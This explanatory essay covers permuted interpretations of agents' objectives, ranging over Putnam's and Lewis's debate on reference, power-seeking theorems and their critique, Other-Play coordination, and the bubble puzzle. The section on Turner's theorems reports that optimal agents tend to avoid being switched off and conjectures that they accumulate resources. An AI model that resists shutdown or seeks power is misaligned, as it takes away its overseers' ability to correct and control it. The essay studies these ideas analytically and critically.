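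| Distance to blue bin | Bin ranked first | Value of going to red | Value of going to blue | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | red | 0.9 | 0.413 | red |
| 5 steps | blue | 0.63 | 0.590 | red |
| 3 steps | red | 0.9 | 0.510 | red |
| 3 steps | blue | 0.63 | 0.729 | blue |

When the blue bin is five steps away, both robots go to the red bin. This is the right choice even for the robot that prefers the blue bin, because the longer trip outweighs the benefit of reaching the better bin. When the blue bin is only three steps away, that robot goes to the blue bin and the other still goes to the red one. Embedding two interpretations in a world can therefore reveal a difference between them or hide it.

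More generally, suppose the blue bin is *d* steps farther away than the red bin, and the less preferred bin has utility *u*. A robot that prefers the blue bin still goes to the red bin if γ*ᵈ* is less than *u*. With a utility of 0.7, this happens once the blue bin is four steps farther away if the discount factor is 0.9, or 36 steps if it is 0.99. A more patient robot will go farther for the bin it prefers, which makes its preferences easier to see.

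Risk can have the same effect as distance. Suppose both bins are one step away, but the left lane leads to the red bin 95 times in 100 and the right lane leads to the blue bin only 60 times in 100. Otherwise, the robot gets stuck and delivers nothing. For a robot that ranks the blue bin first, the left lane is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.6, and the right lane is worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. It therefore goes left, like a robot that ranks the red bin first.

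Two readings are certain to lead to different actions in a given situation only if no action is best under both. The outcomes that the readings swap must therefore affect the choice. If the right lane is closed, both robots go to the red bin, even though one prefers the blue. The robots must also know roughly where their actions lead and choose well, because a robot that moves at random reveals nothing about its ranking.

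An observer who can rearrange the warehouse can often uncover a hidden difference. For example, the observer could move the blue bin from five steps away to four and have the robots update their maps. The robot that ranks the blue bin first would then value it at 0.656 and the red bin at 0.63, so it would change direction, while the other robot would not.

### Putnam's reply: "just more theory"

These tests assume that "red bin" refers to the red bin, and Putnam would ask how the words came to refer to it. In *Models and Reality*, he already allows for evidence from action as well as observation. His observational vocabulary includes "push" and "look at" along with "red" and "hard", and he imagines a complete list of correct verdicts on which of these words apply to which observable things. An ideal scientific theory would fit the whole list, but many interpretations would still make the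 theory true. These interpretations would match on everything observable but differ on what words such as "electron" refer to.

This version of the argument doesn't affect the robot's bins, because people can see and touch them, so the list would include which one is red. Putnam then strengthened the argument by treating only sensations as fixed. On that assumption, even "cat" and "dog" have different referents under different interpretations. The robot's counterpart to a sensation is its camera's output voltage. If we fix only the voltages, we can swap the bins and adjust everything between them and the camera so that the voltages stay the same. Embedding rules this out only because it fixes what the camera responds to, and Putnam asks what entitles us to fix that.

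Putnam also didn't think it would help to include what would happen if someone acted differently. He argued that an interpretation could agree with every fact about how likely each possible action is to produce each observable result. Statements about what would have happened also need interpretation. So the results of the test with ten bins wouldn't satisfy him, even if they included trials that no one ran.

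Putnam concluded that the word "causes" can't fix what other words refer to unless something has already tied it to one particular relation. Suppose the engineers add a sentence to the robot's manual: "The symbol *a* stands for the bin that causes signal *a* in the camera." On the usual reading of "causes", *a* stands for the red bin, which causes that signal. Putnam would treat this sentence as just more theory, because we can reinterpret "causes" too. We can define *causes\** so that a bin causes\* a signal if the other bin causes it. The blue bin then causes\* signal *a*, so if we read "causes" in the manual as "causes\*", the sentence is true with *a* standing for the blue bin.

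### Devitt and Lewis on causation itself

The philosopher Michael Devitt answered Putnam in 1983, and Lewis gave a more general form of the same answer in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Lewis argues that Putnam misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. A causal constraint requires an interpretation to conform to causation itself, rather than to make our sentences about causation true. The blue bin doesn't cause signal *a*, so an interpretation on which *a* stands for the blue bin violates the constraint, however we read the manual.

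Lewis admitted that this answer won't win the argument. A challenger can always ask how the words in the answer get their reference. Repeating the answer begs the question, and any new answer invites the same challenge. But Lewis thought that the defender could still be right, and that the defender's words might refer because of the very constraint they describe.

Lewis also tried to explain why Putnam's reply is tempting. We tend to think that we make our words refer by intending them to, since language is a human convention. If intentions alone fixed reference, any constraint on it would be another of our stipulations, and so part of our theory. Lewis thought the paradox shows that they can't be enough. A robot, for example, has stipulated nothing about its symbols, but light from the red bin still produces one signal and light from the blue bin another.

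This answer shows that a causal constraint could settle what a symbol refers to, but not that causation is the right constraint, which the embedding reply also needs. Lewis found Putnam's conclusion unbelievable, so he was confident that there was some further constraint, whether or not anyone could discover it. In a letter about Barry Taylor's 1989 paper *Just More Theory*, described by the University of Manchester (2017), he conceded that Taylor was probably right that neither side could persuade the other without circular reasoning. He considered the debate a draw but kept his view.

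In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) tries to resolve the paradox without adding a special constraint on interpretations. He argues that we can specify an interpretation only if we can describe the things it assigns to our words. But if we can describe them, we can also tell right assignments from wrong ones, because we can say that "cat" should refer to cats. He compares this to choosing a north pole. We can't pick out a point on a perfectly symmetric mathematical sphere, because nothing distinguishes it from the others, but we can on the Earth, because we have other ways to identify a place.

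Van Fraassen accepts that this works only for our own language. Anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language can't use it, and he thinks it obvious that they might never arrive at a unique translation. An engineer with a printout of the robot's memory is in much the same position. Watching the robot drive to the red bin would help, but the engineer would still need some principle that connects what the robot does to what *a* refers to.

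### Lewis's doubt and Dasgupta's defense of Putnam

Lewis did not think the principle was causal. In his view, causal theories of reference often work, but sometimes descriptions do better. He preferred causal descriptivism, on which a word refers to whatever best fits a description, often one that mentions causes. "Jack the Ripper", for instance, refers to whoever committed certain murders. But as Lewis acknowledged, such descriptions are just more theory, so they can't provide the constraint he needed.

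Lewis looked for it instead in the things that words refer to, building on a proposal by G. H. Merrill. In his view, a thing or class is eligible as a referent if its boundaries follow real similarities and differences. Unlike Merrill, he treated eligibility as a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things, and the class of grue things is less eligible still. "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for things that are, for example, green if first examined before 2000 and blue otherwise. For Lewis, the right interpretation best balances making our theory true with choosing eligible referents.

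In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties. Only a small minority of these properties are natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause.

Eligibility can rule out strange readings of the robot's ranking. Suppose someone says that *a* stands for the red bin in every warehouse the robot visits and for the blue bin everywhere else. No record of the robot's trips could conflict with this reading, but Lewis could reject it as gerrymandered. The red and blue bins are equally natural, though, so eligibility can't determine which of them *a* stands for. The embedding reply therefore has to rely on causation more than Lewis wanted to.

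Shamik Dasgupta defends Putnam against Lewis in a January 2026 draft. In 2018 he had already challenged the idea that natural properties are objectively special. People could classify everything with a system of grue-like properties. They could have their own counterpart to naturalness, which we can call graturalness, and prize theories stated in gratural terms as much as we prize theories stated in natural ones. If nothing makes our system objectively better than theirs, it is unclear why reference should favor natural properties over gratural ones.

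Lewis's answer to Putnam doesn't meet this challenge. He could insist that the constraint is naturalness itself and not the word "natural", but Dasgupta can grant that and ask why the constraint isn't graturalness itself. Lewis could point out that natural properties account for resemblance and causal powers, but the imagined people could have counterparts to those, and a defender of Lewis would have to explain why ours are the ones that count. If no one can, the gerrymandered reading of *a* is possible again, as is any other reading that only eligibility had ruled out.

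## How differently do agents act when given permuted versions of one objective?

Engineers can build one robot for each reading of an objective and watch what the robots do, even if philosophers disagree about what a finished robot's ranking refers to. In a warehouse whose left and right halves mirror each other, two robots whose objectives swap left and right make mirror-image trips. Few environments are this symmetric, and most permutations of an objective don't match any symmetry of the environment. The robots then end up in different places, but many of them may start out the same way.

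### Orbits

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from permuting which state gets which reward. It contains every isomorphic interpretation of the original function.

Suppose a robot is in a warehouse with two gates, each of which locks behind it once it goes through. The left gate leads to a red bin, and the right gate leads to a yard where the robot can choose between a blue, a green and a yellow bin. The four bins have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The robot collects the reward of the bin it ends up at, and time doesn't matter, so it should take whichever gate has the best bin behind it.

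There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Six of them give the red bin the 4, since the other three rewards can go to the other bins in six orders. The remaining 18 put the 4 somewhere in the yard. If we build a robot for each assignment, six go left and 18 go right. Where they stop varies much more than which way they go, with six robots ending up at each of the four bins.

The ratio is three to one because any reward function that sends the robot left can be turned into three that send it right, by exchanging the red bin's reward with that of the blue, green or yellow bin. Six functions that send it left therefore produce 18 distinct functions that send it right.

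Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They compare what an agent can still do after each of two actions, using visit distributions, which record how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. Suppose each action leads to a region that the agent can't reach otherwise, and the visit distributions available in the first region include a relabeled copy of those in the second. Then, for every discount factor, at least as many reward functions in every orbit make only the first action optimal as make only the second optimal. A related theorem compares sets of end states for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless run. The warehouse with two gates is an example of this theorem.

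The yard can lose its advantage if later rewards are worth less. Suppose its bins are one step farther away than the red bin, the discount factor is 0.9, and the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The red bin is then the best choice even when its reward is 0.95, because a reward of 1 in the yard is worth only 0.9. Twelve robots go left to the red bin and twelve go right to the yard. The theorem that holds for every discount factor doesn't apply, because the extra step means that the right side contains no exact copy of the left.

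The "power" in the paper's title is the ability to achieve many different goals. Turner and his co-authors measure it by averaging the best score that an agent can get from a state over a range of reward functions:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the highest expected total reward from state *s*, and subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being there. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each bin's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and a robot that reaches a bin stays there and collects its reward at every step. Power is then 3/4 in the yard, the average value of the largest of three such numbers, and 1/2 at the red bin, the average value of a single one.

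A switched-off machine, like a robot stuck at the red bin, can only remain in its current state. If an agent maximizes average reward and can reach more end states by staying on, avoiding being switched off is optimal under most permutations of a reward function. Turner and his co-authors also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

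### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a fruit is the best outcome in four of them. An agent that chooses the outcome with the lowest utility also gets a fruit in four of the six, although not the same four.

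Permuting the utilities changes what both agents choose, a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. Suppose also that each setting that makes outcomes in a set A more likely than outcomes in a set B has *n* permuted settings that do the opposite, with no duplicates across all these permuted settings. Then each orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that favor B as favor A. The proof uses the same counting argument as the example of the robot and its gates, where *n* is 3.

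Turner and Tadepalli also apply the theorem to the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with five possible first moves in their model. For an agent that takes the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many permutations favor the other four moves as favor going down. An agent that always goes down, whatever its reward function, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

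For a trained agent, the adjustable parameter is the reward function that its developers use in training, which may differ from the agent's own goal. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli warn that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. Retargetability is therefore a claim about how a training process responds to different rewards, and researchers would have to establish that claim for each process.

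### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the mathematics, which he does not dispute, gives little support to the claim that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity permanently.

One objection to claims about what "most" permutations do is that an agent acts on its own reward function, regardless of how agents with the other functions in the orbit would behave. The count would matter if designers could easily have given the agent a permuted function instead. But Thorstad points out that designers use judgment when they choose reward functions, so anyone who thinks they are likely to go that badly wrong has to argue for it. He gives the example of an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would make one of the last three options best, but this is no reason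 to expect a reasonably moral agent to choose one of them.

The robot's behavior depends heavily on how its designers set the rewards. Suppose an engineer gives the red bin the highest reward, but one time in ten a software fault shuffles the four rewards at random. The robot then goes left 92.5% of the time, even though only a quarter of the permutations send it left. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know how often such faults happen and how they change the rewards, and the theorems don't provide that information.

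The count also depends on how finely a model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that going there is optimal under most permutations. Defenders of the argument could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but then they can no longer rely on counting states. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers would have a simple way to keep agents out of trouble. Similarly, if we divide the warehouse's red bin into four compartments with different rewards, four of the seven end states are behind the left gate, so the robot goes left under most permutations.

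Finally, keeping options open is very different from taking over the world. Thorstad notes that an agent that prefers being switched off to any other outcome could switch itself off without contradicting any of the theorems. He also doubts that simple reinforcement learning is a good model of an agent clever enough to overpower humanity. Turner and Tadepalli had already speculated that different reward functions would give more advanced agents different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved.

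The comparison between permuted objectives still holds under these objections, since many robots in an orbit do go through the same gate. The objections apply to using that count to predict how systems that people have designed and trained will behave.

### Equivalent conventions that clash

Permutations can also make agents that share a single reward function fail to coordinate. If a cooperative task has symmetries, several policies may be equally good and differ only in their labels. Agents can settle on any one of these policies if they train together, but may settle on different ones if they train separately.

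*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. One pair of agents may learn in training to choose the third lever, and another pair the seventh. Each pair scores 1, but an agent from the first pair scores nothing when it plays with an agent from the second.

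Two strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine better levers. If each picks one at random, they match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They do much better if both choose the 0.9 lever, which stands out because no other lever gives the same score.

The Other-Play training method finds this solution by training an agent with a randomly relabeled copy of its own policy as a partner. Let Φ be the set of the task's symmetries, and let J(π¹, π²) be the expected score when one player follows π¹ and the other follows π². Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ. Relabeling can swap the 1-point levers with one another, but it always leaves the 0.9 lever in place.

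Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about color or rank. The five colors are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to relabel them. In the results below, a "stranger" is an agent trained separately with the same method.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with a stranger |
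|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents play almost perfectly with their own partners but very badly with agents they didn't train with. Other-Play fixes much of this while barely reducing how well agents play with their own partners. Training agents to predict whether their cards are playable helps even more than Other-Play alone, so symmetry wasn't the only problem.

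Other-Play also helped with human partners. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons with the same deck, tied in two and scored lower in three.

Agents that respect the known symmetries can still adopt arbitrary conventions. Some Other-Play agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however we relabel the colors. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which two players try to choose the same lever out of two, over two rounds. Both choose at random in the first round, then see each other's choice. If they matched, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan guarantees a match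 in the second round if both players follow it, and both plans are optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats won't match one who switches.

### Symmetry and coordination since 2025

Other-Play needs a list of the task's symmetries, which may be hard to find. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, had agents learn relabelings from experience instead. They looked for relabelings that turn the best policies into other equally good ones, even if they don't preserve the rules by which one state leads to another. In Hanabi, agents with 11 learned relabelings averaged 21.64 when playing with strangers. Other-Play agents with all 120 color relabelings averaged 8.61, and agents without any symmetry training averaged 4.02.

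The results in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, were less impressive. The average score with strangers rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the average with training partners fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two shrank mainly because the agents played much worse with their training partners.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no relabelings. It rewards agents during training for keeping their choices random. After training, the agents always take their most probable action. Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus for randomness, an idealized version of the training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the task's symmetries. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a small bonus averaged 24.51 with their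 partners and 15.45 with strangers. With a larger bonus, they played almost as well with strangers as with partners, averaging 24.45 and 24.48 respectively.

The method can fail when a good plan requires players to rely on each other. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or take 1 point and end the game. A correct guess from Bob gains the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, or he can take 1 point without guessing. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" each earn 10 points if both players use the same convention, but lose 10 if they don't. Showing the animal earns 7 points with any competent partner, and agents trained with enough randomness learn to do this.

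If showing the animal deducts 8 points, it still earns 2, which is better than ending the game. But Forkel and colleagues found that when the bonus was large enough to prevent arbitrary conventions, Alice learned to end the game instead, because Bob's guesses during training were too random for her to risk losing 8 points. In Yokai, another cooperative game, closing the gap between partners and strangers required so much randomness that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

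Researchers usually test these methods on agents that run the same code but start training from different random numbers. Companies that agree on a method would each write their own code, which might lead to different conventions. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the details of an Other-Play program to produce 22 versions. They discarded 11 because the agents played poorly even with their own partners. In Yokai, separately trained agents averaged 4.89 with others from the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions. This suggests that Other-Play can work despite differences in code, although the study covered only one game.

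Language models can play a game without having trained on it together, and they can use its wording as well as its payoffs to choose a convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal earns a guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Some smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, avoided relying on a convention by showing the animal. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to show the animal, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

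The words used to describe a game can break a symmetry in its payoffs. In another game, agents coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in order. But alphabetical order can change with the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Even identical models can't always rely on finding the same convention natural. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, it showed Bob the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

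Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving the models a short set of shared principles for avoiding arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently showed the animal. But in games where they could have developed a convention as they played, the same principles made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

Mixed teams don't always score very poorly. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports Hanabi games in which one Grok 3 Mini agent played with one to four o4-mini agents. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The evidence is preliminary, and both models play far worse with copies of themselves than the specialized agents do with their training partners.

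### An agent unsure of its own objective

Other-Play deals with unknown labels by averaging over them. A similar idea underlies Armstrong's rule for an agent that is unsure which of two permuted utility functions, *u* and *v*, is its own.

The easiest case is a symmetric one. Suppose the functions are equally likely and a swap σ turns one into the other, so that *u*(*s*) = *v*(σ(*s*)) for every option *s*, and applying σ twice changes nothing. The agent has no reason to favor either function, so it should maximize *u* + *v*. But symmetry alone doesn't tell the agent what to do if the probabilities are 49% and 51%. Armstrong's permutation argument covers unequal probabilities, as well as permutations that aren't swaps:

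1. Rescale the functions so that they take the same values, and find a permutation ρ such that *u*(*s*) = *v*(ρ(*s*)).
2. Make a copy of the set of options with new labels, and let *i*(*s*) be the copy of *s*. Define a single utility function *w* on the copies by *w*(*i*(*s*)) = *u*(*s*).
3. Treat the agent as certain of *w* but unsure which copy each option leads to. If *u* is right, *s* leads to *i*(*s*). If *v* is right, *s* leads to *i*(ρ⁻¹(*s*)), where ρ⁻¹ reverses ρ. The utility of that copy is *u*(ρ⁻¹(*s*)), which equals *v*(*s*).
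4. Choose the option with the highest expected utility. If *p* is the probability that *u* is right, this means maximizing *p* *u*(*s*) + (1 − *p*) *v*(*s*).

(Armstrong's post has ρ instead of ρ⁻¹ in the third step. This matters only if ρ isn't its own inverse, and the final rule is the same.)

This rule favored the blue bin when readings 1 and 4 of the delivery robot's ranking were equally likely. If reading 1, which ranks the red bin first, instead has probability *p*, the red bin is worth *p* and the blue bin is worth 1 − *p*/4, so the robot should use the red bin only if it is more than 80% confident in reading 1.

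We can also use these steps to check owencb's worry that the result depends on the choice of matching. Suppose we replace *i* with a different matching, such as *j*(*s*) = *i*(ρ(*s*)), and define *w* by *w*(*j*(*s*)) = *u*(*s*). If *v* is right, *s* now leads to *j*(ρ⁻¹(*s*)), which again has utility *v*(*s*). The new labels cancel out, so the rule stays the same, as Armstrong replied.

The choice of scale doesn't cancel out in this way. Armstrong notes that the usual methods of rescaling each function separately all agree in this case, but that this doesn't prove such methods are right in general. If mistakes under reading 1 were twice as serious as mistakes under reading 4, the robot could double reading 1's utilities before adding them up. It should then use the red bin whenever it is more than two-thirds confident in reading 1, rather than 80%.

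## Which reinterpretations leave every action unchanged?

Swapping the red and blue bins in the delivery robot's ranking and map leaves its movements unchanged only if we also swap its camera's signals, because the robot can see which bin is which. But a robot that drops a parcel in the red bin may never find out whether a truck takes the parcel to a customer or to a landfill. Lewis showed in 1983 that we can swap outcomes like these without changing anything an agent does.

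### Lewis's swap

Lewis wanted to know what makes one of a person's inner states a belief that it is raining and another a desire for tea. Part of the answer comes from what he called principles of fit. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. A state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Beliefs and desires should also make sense of what people do, so if they imply that raising a hand is a good way to get what one wants, they should typically cause the intention to raise it.

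Lewis used a simplified model to see how much fit leaves undetermined. An interpretation of a subject consists of two functions. *C* gives each possible world a probability before any evidence arrives, and *V* gives each world a number for how desirable it is. Evidence rules out some worlds and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. An action's desirability is the average *V* of the worlds in which the subject takes it, weighted by their updated probabilities. *C* and *V* fit the subject if, whatever evidence came in, the subject would take an action at least as desirable as any alternative. Fit therefore depends on all of the subject's behavioral dispositions.

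Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the subject receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Suppose someone meets a collector for a charity that works abroad, and can either donate or keep the money. The charity may help people, or it may harm them by funding a militia. It sends donors the same newsletter either way, so they will never know which it does. The person has not decided yet and gives donating and keeping the money a probability of 0.5 each.

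| World | What happens | Probability and value | After swapping w1 and w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | donates, and the charity helps people | 0.45, 10 | 0.05, −10 |
| w2 | donates, and the charity harms people | 0.05, −10 | 0.45, 10 |
| w3 | keeps the money; the charity is a helpful one | 0.45, 1 | 0.45, 1 |
| w4 | keeps the money; the charity is a harmful one | 0.05, 1 | 0.05, 1 |

The two worlds with a donation have a total probability of 0.5 and an average value of (0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 10) / 0.5 = 8. Keeping the money is worth 1, so the person donates. After the swap, the total and the average are unchanged, because the same numbers appear in a different order. But on the new reading, the person wants strangers to suffer, thinks a donation will probably make them suffer, and donates for that reason.

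The swap also gives the same result whether we make it before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose the person had earlier assigned a probability of 0.8 to meeting a collector. Then w1 had a probability of 0.36 and w2 had 0.04, and meeting the collector divided both by 0.8. If we swap the worlds before the meeting, they start at 0.04 and 0.36 and end at 0.05 and 0.45, just as they do if we swap them afterwards. This holds for any evidence, because the person's evidence is the same in both worlds, so it either rules out both or divides both probabilities by the same number.

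Elliott (2023) points out in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis's full principle also constrains how inner states follow one another. If evidence moves a subject from one state to another, updating the beliefs ascribed to the first state must give the beliefs ascribed to the second. The swapped reading also passes this test, because it doesn't matter whether the swap or the update comes first.

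A newspaper exposé wouldn't reveal what a donor wants, even if they stopped giving after reading that the charity funds a militia. On the ordinary reading, the article raises the probability that the charity is harmful to 0.8, so donating is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. But newspapers sometimes print false stories, so each world in which the person reads a true exposé has an equivalent in which the story is false. Swapping those worlds gives a person who takes the article as a sign that the charity does good. Donating is again worth −6, and this person stops because they don't want to help anyone.

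Lewis argued that enough swaps of this kind can turn any reasonable interpretation into a perverse one that fits equally well. Under such an interpretation, the subject might expect nature to stop following its usual patterns outside their view, or want everything they never see to be horrible. Lewis admitted that his simplifications were "dire". His model left out, among other things, intentions, changes in basic values, the limits of people's logical abilities and the causal side of acting for a reason. He conjectured that adding them back would not remove the problem.

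The swapped reading of the donor is isomorphic to the original, since it assigns the same pairs of probability and value to different worlds. Swapping the delivery robot's two bins does not give an isomorphic reading, because a world where the robot sees its parcel land in the red bin is not equivalent to one where it sees the parcel land in the blue bin.

### The bubble puzzle

Lewis's argument takes up less than two pages, but *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) works it out in detail and names it the bubble puzzle. In the opening example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, beyond his reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he can catch them. Two explanations fit his action equally well. The obvious one is that Karl wants to be rich and believes that he lives in a normal world. The other is that he believes things behave normally only within a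 few hundred miles of him, and wants to be rich in a world like that.

A person's bubble is a part of the world large enough to determine what evidence they receive and what they do. For any world, we can describe a twin that is the same inside the bubble but has nothing outside it. The world and its twin are equivalent in Lewis's sense.

Williams's proof relies on evidential decision theory, in the version developed by Richard Jeffrey. On this theory, the value of an action X is

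v(X) = Σ p(Y | X) v(X and Y),

where the sum runs over any set of mutually exclusive possibilities Y that together cover every case. We can choose these possibilities by sorting worlds into cells, so that two worlds share a cell only if no possible evidence and no possible action distinguishes them. Every action then consists of whole cells, and its value depends only on the cells' probabilities and average values. Evidence rules out some cells and raises the others in proportion. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of worlds within a surviving cell, so the average value of that cell stays the same. Any two interpretations that agree about the cells therefore recommend the same actions after any evidence.

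This result allows much more than swapping. In the donation example, we could put the whole probability of 0.5 on w2, with a value of 8. We could give w1 and w2 a probability of 0.25 each and a value of 8 each, so that the donor doesn't care whether the charity helps or harms. Or we could assign numbers only to the cell and none to the worlds in it, which would leave the donor with no attitude to the distant strangers. These readings fit the donor's behavior as well as the original does, but they aren't isomorphic to it, because they change the numbers and not just which worlds get them.

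Some theorems recover an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, but they need preferences over a very wide range of options. As Williams points out, nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over. He argues that even if God offered Karl that choice, the fly's fate would not be one of Karl's possible actions, because Karl would still have to tell God what he had chosen, and telling God would be his action.

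The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. If people directly perceive only patterns of color and directly act only by trying to move their bodies, the bubble is no bigger than the person. If a stargazer's evidence includes the stars themselves, the bubble extends to the stars but is still limited.

Williams takes the puzzle as evidence that fit is not the only constraint on interpretation, rather than concluding that people can't think about anything outside their bubbles. An idealist like George Berkeley could avoid the puzzle by denying that worlds can differ in ways that make no difference to experience. Each cell would then contain only one world, so there would be nothing to swap. But the strangers whom the charity helps would be constructions out of someone's experiences, which is a lot to accept in order to solve a problem about interpretation.

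The proof assumes that people learn things with certainty, but its conclusion can also hold for uncertain evidence. If a glimpse in bad light raises the probability of a dagger only to 0.9, Jeffrey's rule gives any claim X the new probability 0.9 p(X | dagger) + 0.1 p(X | no dagger). If the cells separate worlds with a dagger from worlds without one, two interpretations that agree about the cells still agree after the update, because the weighted average is the same for both.

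The argument would fail if experience, such as a friend's testimony, could directly set the probability of living in a bubble to, say, 0.0001. Normal worlds and their twins would then belong to different cells. Williams allows for this possibility but notes that philosophers have no settled account of which probabilities experience sets directly, so anyone who relies on the possibility would have to supply one.

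### Evidential and causal decision theory

Many philosophers reject evidential decision theory because of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has placed a closed box next to an open box that contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to leave the open box, and is empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory, which Lewis held, recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

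In the version that Williams considers, we group worlds by background conditions that the agent's action can't affect. We calculate the value of the action under each background *k* and weight it by the probability of *k*, whether or not the agent takes the action:

u(X) = Σ*ₖ* p(*k*) Σ p(Y | X and *k*) v(X and Y and *k*).

Donating doesn't change whether the charity is helpful or harmful, so that is a background condition. On the original reading, the charity is harmful with probability 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so donating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If we swap only w1 and w2, the probability that the charity is harmful becomes 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Donating is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, which is less than the value of keeping the money.

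| Reading | Probability that the charity is harmful | Donating (evidential) | Donating (causal) | Keeping the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| w1 and w2 swapped | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| w1 and w2 swapped, and w3 and w4 swapped | 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The second reading no longer explains why the person donates, because it gives them the odd belief that the charity is harmful with probability 0.9 if they donate but only 0.1 if they keep the money. For someone who wants to do harm, evidential decision theory treats this correlation as a reason to donate, while causal decision theory ignores it.

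In Williams's own example, an agent is deciding whether to announce progressive taxation, in a world that is either normal throughout or has hellfire outside the agent's bubble. A similar swap lowers the expected utility of the announcement from 7.8 to −45 and that of saying nothing from −2 to −50, so the announcement is still the better choice. The donation example shows that a swap can also change the choice.

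The argument also works if we swap whole backgrounds. When w3 and w4 trade places too, the person thinks the charity is probably harmful whether or not they donate, and donating is worth 8 under both theories. Williams proves that every action keeps its causal expected utility under any permutation of the backgrounds, if each background's probability, along with the probabilities and values of all its cells, moves to the background that replaces it. This holds provided that each exchanged background is compatible with every combination of evidence and action.

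Lewis's original swap therefore fails under the causal decision theory he accepted, but his conjecture that a more realistic model would still allow perverse interpretations holds up on this point. Elliott sets out Lewis's theory in evidential terms and says that the difference from the causal theory shouldn't matter much to the discussion. That is fair for the conclusion, but the causal theory needs a different proof.

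### Eligibility and humanity

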